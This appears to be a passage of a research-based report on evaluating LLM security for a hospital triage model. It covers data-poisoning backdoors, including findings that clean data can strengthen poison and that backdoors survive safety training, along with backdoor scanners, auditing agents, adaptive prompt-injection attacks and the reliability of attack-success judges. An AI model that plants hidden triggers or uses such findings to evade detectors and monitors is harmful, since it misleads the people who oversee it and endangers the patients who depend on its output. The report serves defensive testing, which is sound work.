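The labelling attack is the closest to triage, because the attacker wants the model to give the wrong label. Llama 3.1 8B resisted that attack better than any other model, but it was the easiest to train to answer harmful requests. If the hospital tested this model with only the labelling attack, the result would be falsely reassuring. Model size doesn't predict vulnerability either, since the 70-billion-parameter model was among the most vulnerable to attacks with two of the goals and nearly immune to those with a third.

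Li and colleagues found similar differences when they reran published attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but lost much of their effect on recent open ones. Another attack plants a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Earlier researchers had reported near-perfect results with it on larger models, but it failed completely on the models Li and colleagues tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. A published success rate, whether high or low, therefore can't replace a trial on the hospital's own base model.

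### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data to poisoned data can strengthen the poison's effect. They compared models trained on poisoned examples alone with models trained on a mix of poisoned examples and clean ones of the same kind. The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared when the trigger was present.

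| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving answers that a judge model labels misaligned | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading handwritten digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The first three rows come from the language model Qwen3 8B and the last from a small image classifier. The 6.7% is about the same as the model's rate before fine-tuning, so the poison alone had almost no effect. The researchers kept the size of the training set fixed in that experiment, so the mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples, but it produced more than twice as many misaligned answers.

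Longer training doesn't explain the effect. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the German poison alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had needed, and it still never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned examples, again without clean data, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

They suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose the model estimates how strongly to show the planted behaviour like this:

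behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

"Task" is 1 for prompts like those in the training data and 0 for others, and "trigger" is 1 when the trigger is present. In every poisoned example, the task, trigger and behaviour all equal 1. Any values of a and b that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly, and training tends to put most of the weight on a. The model then links the behaviour to the task, so the behaviour doesn't appear when testers ask about something else.

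In the clean examples, the task is 1, the trigger is 0 and the behaviour is 0. That forces a towards 0 and b towards 1, so the model links the behaviour to the trigger and also shows the behaviour when the trigger appears in other kinds of prompt. This greatly simplifies a very large network, but it fits the finding that the German backdoor disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned examples.

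These results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Their fine-tuning sets always contained as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples with it, so their models may already have had all the contrast they needed. The newer finding also has exceptions. In one run with 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the Gemma model learned to answer in German 74.0% of the time.

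The hospital's trial therefore has to use the same mixture of data as the real training. If the hospital tests a contractor's batch of records by training a model on that batch alone, the model may look fine. The same batch could produce a backdoor once the hospital adds its own clean records, because those records provide the contrast. Screening each batch separately could miss the problem for the same reason.

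### Scanning a model's weights

Even a careful trial can't show whether the finished model contains a backdoor, so some tests search the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, needs only the model files, so the tester doesn't have to know the trigger, the planted behaviour or the training data.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore has the model generate 510 samples of text and looks for recurring strings. It then puts pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, give less varied answers and depart from what it would normally write. Finally, the scanner tries the ten most suspicious strings on a set of test prompts and compares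 the answers with the model's usual ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 (87.8%) of the 41 that gave a fixed reply after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still raise no alarms about one time in 18.

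The scanner found all 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small Qwen model. The five fixed-reply backdoors it missed had final scores close to zero, so a missed backdoor doesn't show up as a borderline result that somebody might investigate.

Two rival detectors did worse in the same tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT found 76.9% of the backdoors and ICLScan found 41.6%, compared with 83.3% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT only works on fixed replies, and ICLScan requires the tester to know the planted behaviour. Both did worse than their own developers claimed, which is a reason to be careful with the scanner's figures too until other researchers test it on their own backdoors.

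*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether a model will reveal its trigger through sampling, using a backdoor that responds to a theme instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had anything to do with that theme. The paper didn't test the rest of the scanner, but the later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the samples.

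The hospital would also need to adapt the scanner's last step before relying on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A backdoor that lowers each patient's urgency by one level produces neither, so the hospital would need a score based on changes in urgency. The researchers expect users to add scores for other behaviours.

### Auditing the whole fine-tuning job

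The hospital has the training data and the base model as well as the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, that uses all three. It could read training examples, query both models, run a standard set of harmful requests and adapt those requests to the suspected attack. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers audited each of eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times with every combination of tools. The table shows the share of audits that detected an attack at three false-alarm rates.

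| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The first two rows are further evidence against relying on ordinary questions. An agent that could only question the models detected almost nothing. Access to the training data helped because the agent could look for a pattern, such as a recurring phrase or a code, and use it in its requests.

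The main result, 56.2% detection with all tools, depends heavily on allowing a 1% false-alarm rate. Each combination of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, so that rate means a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection with all tools would have dropped to 6.2%, while the simpler combination in the fourth row would still have detected 45.3%. The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different for others.

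Some of the false alarms were partly justified, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals and the agent sometimes noticed this. Only some of the eight attacks involved a backdoor with a trigger phrase, so 56.2% isn't a detection rate for backdoors. A newer model might be a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, but the hospital would have to test that on fine-tuned models it already knows to be harmless or compromised.

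### Looking for a known behaviour

A hospital knows which model output it fears most, such as a low urgency level for a seriously ill patient, even if it doesn't know what trigger an attacker would use. Hughes and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps when the tester has the model's weights but neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

The most successful method in the study was to add the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, try every item on about 150 prompts and rank the items by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. Three more sophisticated methods, which construct a suspicious input step by step, found general jailbreaks but never the real trigger.

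These results are optimistic because the researchers had put the trigger on the list of strings to test. A real tester's list might not contain it, and no list of single tokens would contain a long phrase or a theme. High-scoring strings were also common in some models that were easy to jailbreak. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of the random tokens had a success rate of at least 53%, so a high score there was weak evidence of a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

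| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model files | 36 of 41 fixed replies, 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | None on 13 clean models |
| Auditing agent with all tools | The training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model | 56.2% of audits | 1% of audits of harmless models |
| Ranked list of tokens | The model, a known behaviour and a list that contains the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings | Many in models that are easy to jailbreak |

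### What an alarm means

Researchers usually test detectors on collections with many poisoned models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes experiments in which about half of the models were backdoored. This is a sensible way to measure detection, but poisoned models are probably much rarer on a model-sharing site, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

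Suppose a detector finds 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a collection where half the models are poisoned, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, it raises on average about 11 false alarms for every correct one, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. The hospital should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. If the detector also outputs a suspected trigger, the hospital can add it to some notes and see whether the urgency levels change.

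### Poison in a downloaded base model

If the base model already contains a backdoor, neither checking the hospital's archive nor comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one will reveal it, since both models may have it. The auditing agent has the same limitation, because Egler and colleagues assumed that the original model was harmless.

As a first step, the hospital should download the model files from the maker's own page and, if the maker publishes a hash, compare it with the hash of the download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in the model files from a backdoor in the weights. The code can run as soon as somebody loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners look for it. They don't detect a backdoor in the weights, so a poisoned model can pass a scan. A matching hash doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because the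 maker may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove an inherited backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from their models, and that training against attacks made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger, but concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning does not reliably clean a model.

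The hospital should scan the base model before building on it, while it can still choose another. It should also scan the fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes. The evidence for scanning the base model is weaker, though, because Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that backdoors came from fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to poison from pre-training. Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks from another, so a check at one stage can't replace the others.

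Microsoft recommends using its scanner as one of several defences. Another defence for the triage system could be a fixed rule, separate from the model, that alerts a nurse whenever the model assigns level 4 or 5 to a patient with dangerously low oxygen or blood pressure. The rule would miss patients whose measurements look normal, but it would work for both backdoors and ordinary mistakes, and nobody would need to know the trigger.

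## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

Most of the tests described so far use a fixed list of attacks, which the tester settles on before seeing how the model responds. Real attackers can change an attack that fails and try again, and some tests imitate them. The two kinds of test count different things:

fixed-list rate = attacks on the list that succeed ÷ all attacks on the list

adaptive rate = goals achieved within a set number of attempts ÷ all goals tried

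Suppose the hospital puts 100 published injections into referral letters, one at a time, and none changes an urgency level. The fixed-list rate is 0%, but the hospital can't extend that result to other texts, because the 100 aren't a random sample of what attackers will send. Attackers abandon whatever fails and look for something that works, and they need to find it only once.

### Twelve defences tested again

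*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including protective system prompts, fine-tuning on examples of attacks, and separate filters. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For one fine-tuned model, the success rate was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with adapted ones.

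These are worst-case figures. For each defence, the researchers picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed and gave it a lot of computing power, to find out whether anyone could break the defence at all. They didn't measure how many ordinary attackers would manage it. But the original near-zero rates clearly didn't show what a determined attacker could do.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap for a small model, Qwen3 4B. Defences with low attack success rates on fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% on adaptive ones. Part of that gap comes from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 that were already known to be vulnerable.

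The strongest models have since become much harder to hijack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The Google DeepMind researchers set groups of cooperating AI agents to attack seven models in 100 scenarios. The agents had to make the model take a particular action unrelated to the user's task. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which they succeeded against four of the models. The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and the stronger one on Gemini 4 Argon.

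| Model attacked | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon looks immune in the first column but fails in a third of the scenarios in the last. An adaptive rate therefore holds only for a particular attacker and number of attempts. The rates might also be lower for harmful goals, because the actions in this test were mostly harmless in themselves and a model may be more likely to take them. The last two rows matter most to the hospital, since Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight models and even the weaker attacker nearly always succeeded against them.

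### Four sources of attacks

A tester can take attacks from a public list, have a program search for them, train a model to write them, or ask people, known as red-teamers, to invent them.

| Source | Cost | Repeatability | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed public list | Low | High, because every model faces the same attacks | Low against recent models, which may have trained on the list |
| Automated search | Hundreds of attempts per task | Moderate, because each run can find different attacks | High with enough attempts, but a search can also fail completely |
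| Model trained to write attacks | High to train, much lower to use | Low for outsiders, because companies rarely release these models | High, depending on the model and its training |
| Human red-teamers | High, because people need time and pay | Low, because people learn and change their approach | High, especially with many skilled people |

A search program works on one task at a time, changing its attempts in response to the results. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two search methods that allowed about 250 attempts per task. Each also needed one model to rewrite the attacks and another to score them. A trained attack model does most of its learning beforehand and can then write attacks for tasks it has never seen. The training can take a great deal of computing power. OpenAI used about as much for GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training runs.

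*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to about $4.60 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running the contest. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

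Studies disagree on whether people or automated tools are better at finding successful attacks. On a selection of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 69% of the time, while their human red-teamers together succeeded every time. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a search program found 47 weaknesses in one model, compared with 12 for human experts, 18 for ready-made templates and 23 for an earlier automated tool. Each method had the same number of queries. GPT-Red, described earlier, also beat human testers.

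The studies gave people very different chances to succeed. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants, in which a success by any one of them counted. Wei and colleagues, who were testing their own tool, limited their experts to the same number of queries as the program, which removes the advantage of a crowd. A fair comparison needs equal budgets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) reversed the ranking of two automated attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts.

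The hospital is unlikely to get the strongest attackers. Kurakin and colleagues found that outsiders can rerun almost none of the published adaptive attacks on new models, because most researchers withhold their code or attack models to prevent misuse. The one openly available tool they could run succeeded in only 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases, while a version of their own attacker succeeded in 6. If the hospital runs an openly available tool and it finds little, the tool may simply be weak.

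### What the attacker knows

"Adaptive" can mean that the attacker knows how the defence works, or that they can keep trying and learn from the results. He et al. call the first "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive". A test report should state which sense applies, because an attacker may have one advantage without the other.

Nasr and colleagues also distinguish three levels of access to the model: the attacker may have the weights, may see only the model's answers and the probabilities behind its choice of words, or may see only the answers. More knowledge usually helps the attacker. Against one defence, their attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, letting the attacker read the model's reasoning raised the success rate from 27% to 39% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 0% to 8% against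 Gemini 4 Argon.

Tests can also overstate the danger by giving attackers more knowledge or access than they would really have. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find this out first, so the organisers treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Similarly, *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) treats text attacks as the realistic threat, and attacks on the numbers into which a model converts text as a worst-case stress test.

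A patient at the triage tablet may never see their urgency level, and someone who sends a letter usually sees no result, so neither can easily learn from a failed attempt. But anyone can download the hospital's base model, so an attacker who learned its name could practise in private. Fine-tuning may change which attacks work, but Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked on several families of models. The hospital could therefore test once with realistic assumptions about the attacker and once with an attacker who knows the whole design. A large difference in results would mean that the system's safety depends heavily on keeping its design secret.

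### Training on the test

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much this can raise scores on reasoning tests. A model trained on data that included three copies of six benchmarks scored 53.3% on average, while one trained on a similar amount of clean data scored 42.5%. The effect on attack test scores may be different.

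Removing exact copies of test prompts from the training data isn't enough, because prompts that closely resemble them can have a similar effect. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), researchers added 419 harmless prompts containing security-related words to the training data of two fine-tuned injection detectors that had raised too many false alarms. None of the added prompts came from the test. False alarms almost disappeared on harmless prompts that the researchers had curated themselves, but largely remained on those from outside sources.

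Two common precautions rule out simple memorisation, but neither shows how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of attack. The first is to avoid reusing exact prompts. *HARC* (2026) reports that some of its training data shared topics with its attack tests but no exact prompts. The second is to test on held-out requests from the same dataset. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained on 100 HarmBench requests and tested on 100 others, disguised in the same format. A stricter method is to keep an entire dataset out of training. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which ordinary splits of the data made detectors look better than this stricter test did.

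Accuracy can drop sharply on new attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten safety-filter models on public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The filter with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard 8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop among the ten was about 6.5 percentage points.

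Young suspects that the filters had trained on the public prompts, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The public set included hundreds of harmless conversations, while almost all the new prompts were harmful. Many of the new prompts also presented the request as business or research, so the new set may have been harder. Even so, a hospital that chose Qwen3Guard on its public score would have badly overestimated how well the filter handles such requests.

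A model may also learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one possible reason why three of its eight systems produced fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Testers can check for this by writing harmless requests in the same form. If the model refuses those too, its good score partly reflects over-refusal.

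### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large collection of attacks can be much less varied than its size suggests. He et al. found evidence of this by comparing two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran both against two small models on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. They then trained each model to resist the attacks from one tool or the other, and tested the trained models with three attacks that hadn't been used in training.

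Against Qwen3 4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also produced the larger collection for both models. The table shows how many times, out of 40 test cases, the most successful of the three new attacks worked after training. In imitation training, the model copies correct actions recorded earlier. In reward training, it chooses its own actions and receives a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

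| Model and training | Attacks collected, RL-Hammer | Attacks collected, PISmith | Cases lost after RL-Hammer training | Cases lost after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reward | 4,282 | 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitation | 4,282 | 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 1,671 | 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 1,671 | 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

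The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is more than two cases. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size. In the Help Net Security article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results show that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a more resistant model, but not that larger collections generally make models weaker.

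He and colleagues attribute this to both tools repeatedly rewording a few successful strategies. The tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so a tool could satisfy them without finding a new strategy. To test the explanation, the researchers grouped the collected attacks by strategy and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell. For their own tool, which earns extra reward for new strategies, it reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The scores fit the explanation, but they depend on one set of unfamiliar attacks and on the language model's judgement.

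The same repetition can distort a test. Suppose 950 of 1,000 attacks are rewordings of one strategy and the other 50 are split evenly among five other strategies. If a model always resists the first strategy and never resists the others, the attack success rate is 5%, although five of the six strategies work every time. Deleting identical texts, as Dziemian and colleagues did with their contest entries, doesn't remove rewordings. A report that mentions thousands of attacks should also give the number of strategies and the result for each.

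### Why fixed sets are still useful

Fixed attack sets take little effort to run, and anyone with the same list and settings can repeat the test. They are especially useful after fine-tuning, because the old and new versions of the model face identical attacks. An adaptive attacker will send different attacks to each version, so one may score worse only because the attacker found a good approach sooner.

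Maple and colleagues make a similar argument for repeatable tests. Their October 2026 version of the MLCommons test, like the earlier one, pairs plain requests with disguised ones, starting from 264 requests. Across the eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack.

Newly written attacks aren't always stronger than old ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker that sometimes did worse than a blunt fixed attack, mostly against weak defences. Automated searches for attacks can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. *RAISED* (2026) ran PISmith against its own fine-tuned defence and several others, but PISmith usually never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence that its defence can withstand adaptive attacks, and claims resistance only to fixed ones.

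### Combining the two

Some tests start with a fixed attack and adapt it only if it fails. In the adaptive version of *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that read web pages, a program first tries the injection already on the page, then revises it based on what the agent did. The tester defines success before the first attempt, so the fixed and adaptive attacks are judged on the same cases and by the same standard.

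Contests can also supply new fixed sets. Dziemian and colleagues turned their contest's successful entries into a benchmark of 2,679 attacks and planned to update it every quarter. Regular updates are necessary because such sets quickly become less effective. Kurakin and colleagues note that by autumn 2026, replayed contest attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, while their own adaptive attacker still succeeded in a third of its scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon.

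Large developers often use several sources of attacks at once. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, covers an automated attacker, the recurring contest and a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for attacks that work. The hospital could do something similar on a smaller scale by running a fixed set after every fine-tune and doing adaptive testing before the first release and after major changes. It can add any new attack that works to the fixed set, but it then needs to rerun the previous version of the model on the enlarged set. Otherwise, a difference between the two versions' results could come from the added attacks rather than the change in the model.

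## How the answers are judged

Every attack success rate depends on which attempts count as successes. A program can check an urgency level, but free text needs a judge, and two judges can give very different rates for the same answers.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a program that looks for certain words. In a jailbreak test, it might search each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count the attack as successful if it finds none. In an injection test, it searches for something the attacker told the model to write. One detector in the free testing tool garak records a successful injection whenever the answer contains that text.

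A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort answers into categories. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, labels answers as safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench's classifier learned from 2,640 human-labelled answers to decide whether a model complied with a request. garak has a classifier that looks only for refusals and counts every other answer as a successful attack. Because these classifiers judge different things, they can disagree about the same answer. If a model responds to a dangerous request by explaining the risks without giving any usable detail, Llama Guard may label the answer safe while a refusal classifier counts it as a successful attack.

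A general language model can also judge the answers. The tester gives it the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and decides which scores count as a successful attack.

Finally, people can read the answers. This is slow and expensive, but researchers measure the other judges against it. They often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two judges will sometimes agree by luck:

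kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement of 0.61 among human readers, measured with a version of kappa for larger groups. The kappa between a GPT-4 judge and people was 0.54 on graded scores and 0.79 when they judged only whether an answer was harmful.

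*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers. The percentages it reports are consistent with 38 harmful answers and 62 harmless ones. With that split, one can calculate the attack success rate each judge would have reported.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Harmful answers missed | Attack success rate (experts: 38%) |
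|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a scoring guide | 92% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 36% |
| Word matching | 62% | 53.2% | 13.2% | 66% |

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) also found word matching much weaker, with a kappa of 0.37 compared with over 0.80 for the best judges fine-tuned for that benchmark. Word matching can also undercount unsafe answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), it labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

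Language models are not always good judges. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. On one set of human-labelled answers, plain language-model judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the model. On another set, matching the opening words of each answer scored 0.74. The 0.74 is less impressive than it looks, because 45% of the answers in that set were harmful and flagging every answer would have scored 0.62.

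### Common mistakes

A model that notices an attack may mention it. Suppose a referral letter tells the triage model to include a certain word in its reason, and the model quotes the word only to say that it ignored the instruction. A program that searches for the word will record a successful attack. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) discusses a similar case, in which a model summarises a document correctly but mentions the planted keyword. On the paper's strict definition, the attack failed because it didn't take over the task. The paper also suggests a looser measure that counts any visible effect of the attack. Either measure can be useful, but a report has to specify which one the tester used.

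Marking proper refusals as failures can ruin a whole test. *Our Security Tests Were Lying to Us*, a post on the practitioner's blog Jared's AI Journey (2026), describes jailbreak tests in which only 4 of 43 combinations of prompt and version passed. When the developers read the flagged answers, all of them turned out to be proper refusals. This is only one developer's account, but reading a few answers would show whether any other test has the same problem.

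Judges disagree more about partial successes than about full ones. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judges to 14,560 injection attempts. The judges counted almost the same share as full successes, 5.6% and 5.3%, but the first counted 2.0% as partial successes and the second 7.3%. A tester who merged the two categories would report either 7.6% or 12.6%, depending on the judge.

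A model that complies with a request doesn't always produce harmful text. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative. The SORRY-Bench classifier counted both answers as compliance, but one was a harmless remark about the economy. A separate tool that scores offensive language from 0 to 1 gave the harmless remark 0.04 and the other answer 0.90.

### Judging answers to attacks

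Judges may do worse on attacked models than on the ordinary answers that developers use to check them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 HarmBench requests, which the researchers sent to four open models, both plainly and with four automated attacks. They kept only the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of these. Only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints this share as 78%, but that contradicts its own counts.)

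The researchers then tried four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a set of answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. With plain requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

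These figures don't apply to every answer in an ordinary test, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. It left out the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. The sample is strong evidence that false alarms can be common, but it can't be used to estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed. The four judges were also specialised classifiers, and current general models may do better. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, agreement between a Claude judge and a human reader on 185 answers had a kappa of 0.86. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 15,822 answers to Bengali prompts and found attack success rates of 53.6% and 50.0%. They also ranked the tested models almost identically, but their agreement doesn't prove that they were right.

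False alarms are a particular problem in adaptive tests, where the attacker keeps trying until the judge reports a success. If the judge correctly clears a share c of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n failed attempts is:

chance of a false alarm = 1 − cⁿ

With c = 0.95, this is 40% after 10 attempts. One attack that Schwinn and colleagues tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last once they allowed for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

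### Judging fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can produce kinds of answers that are rare in a judge's training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues got single-letter replies from models trained on multiple-choice questions, and Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. Versions of Qwen3 4B that wrote less coherent text, as measured by perplexity, generally had higher rates of answers labelled harmful.

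The same error can make a repair look better than it is. The researchers also tried SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes from fine-tuning to preserve more of the safety training. On the multiple-choice task, it cut Qwen3 4B's measured rate of harmful answers from 48.7% to as little as 4.5%. But it also made the answers more coherent, so some of that improvement probably came from Llama Guard being able to judge them.

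The choice of judge can change the direction of a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used both Llama Guard and the SORRY-Bench classifier on models trained with general instructions. For Llama 3.2 1B, the share of answers Llama Guard judged harmful often fell between the first and fifth pass through the training data, while the share the SORRY-Bench classifier judged compliant rose. This may partly explain why their findings differ from those of Fraser and colleagues, who mainly used the SORRY-Bench classifier and found that further training left models no safer or made them worse. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard and found that safety often recovered. The two papers also used different training settings, and, as described earlier, the results depended on the benchmark too.

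Scores can vary even when the judge, benchmark and training data stay the same. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models. They trained five copies of each model, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, one copy of Llama 3.2 1B complied with 73% of the harmful requests and another with 82%.

Scores also varied between repeated tests of a single copy, generally more for fine-tuned models than for base models. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average compliance but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. One copy refused a request in one run and complied with it in another. A hospital that ran each test once could easily mistake a difference of a few points for an effect of its training data.

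### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong, they can estimate the true attack success rate. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge catches and c the share of failed attempts that it correctly clears. The observed rate q then contains both real successes and false alarms:

q = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × (1 − c)

Rearranging this gives:

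true rate = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges.

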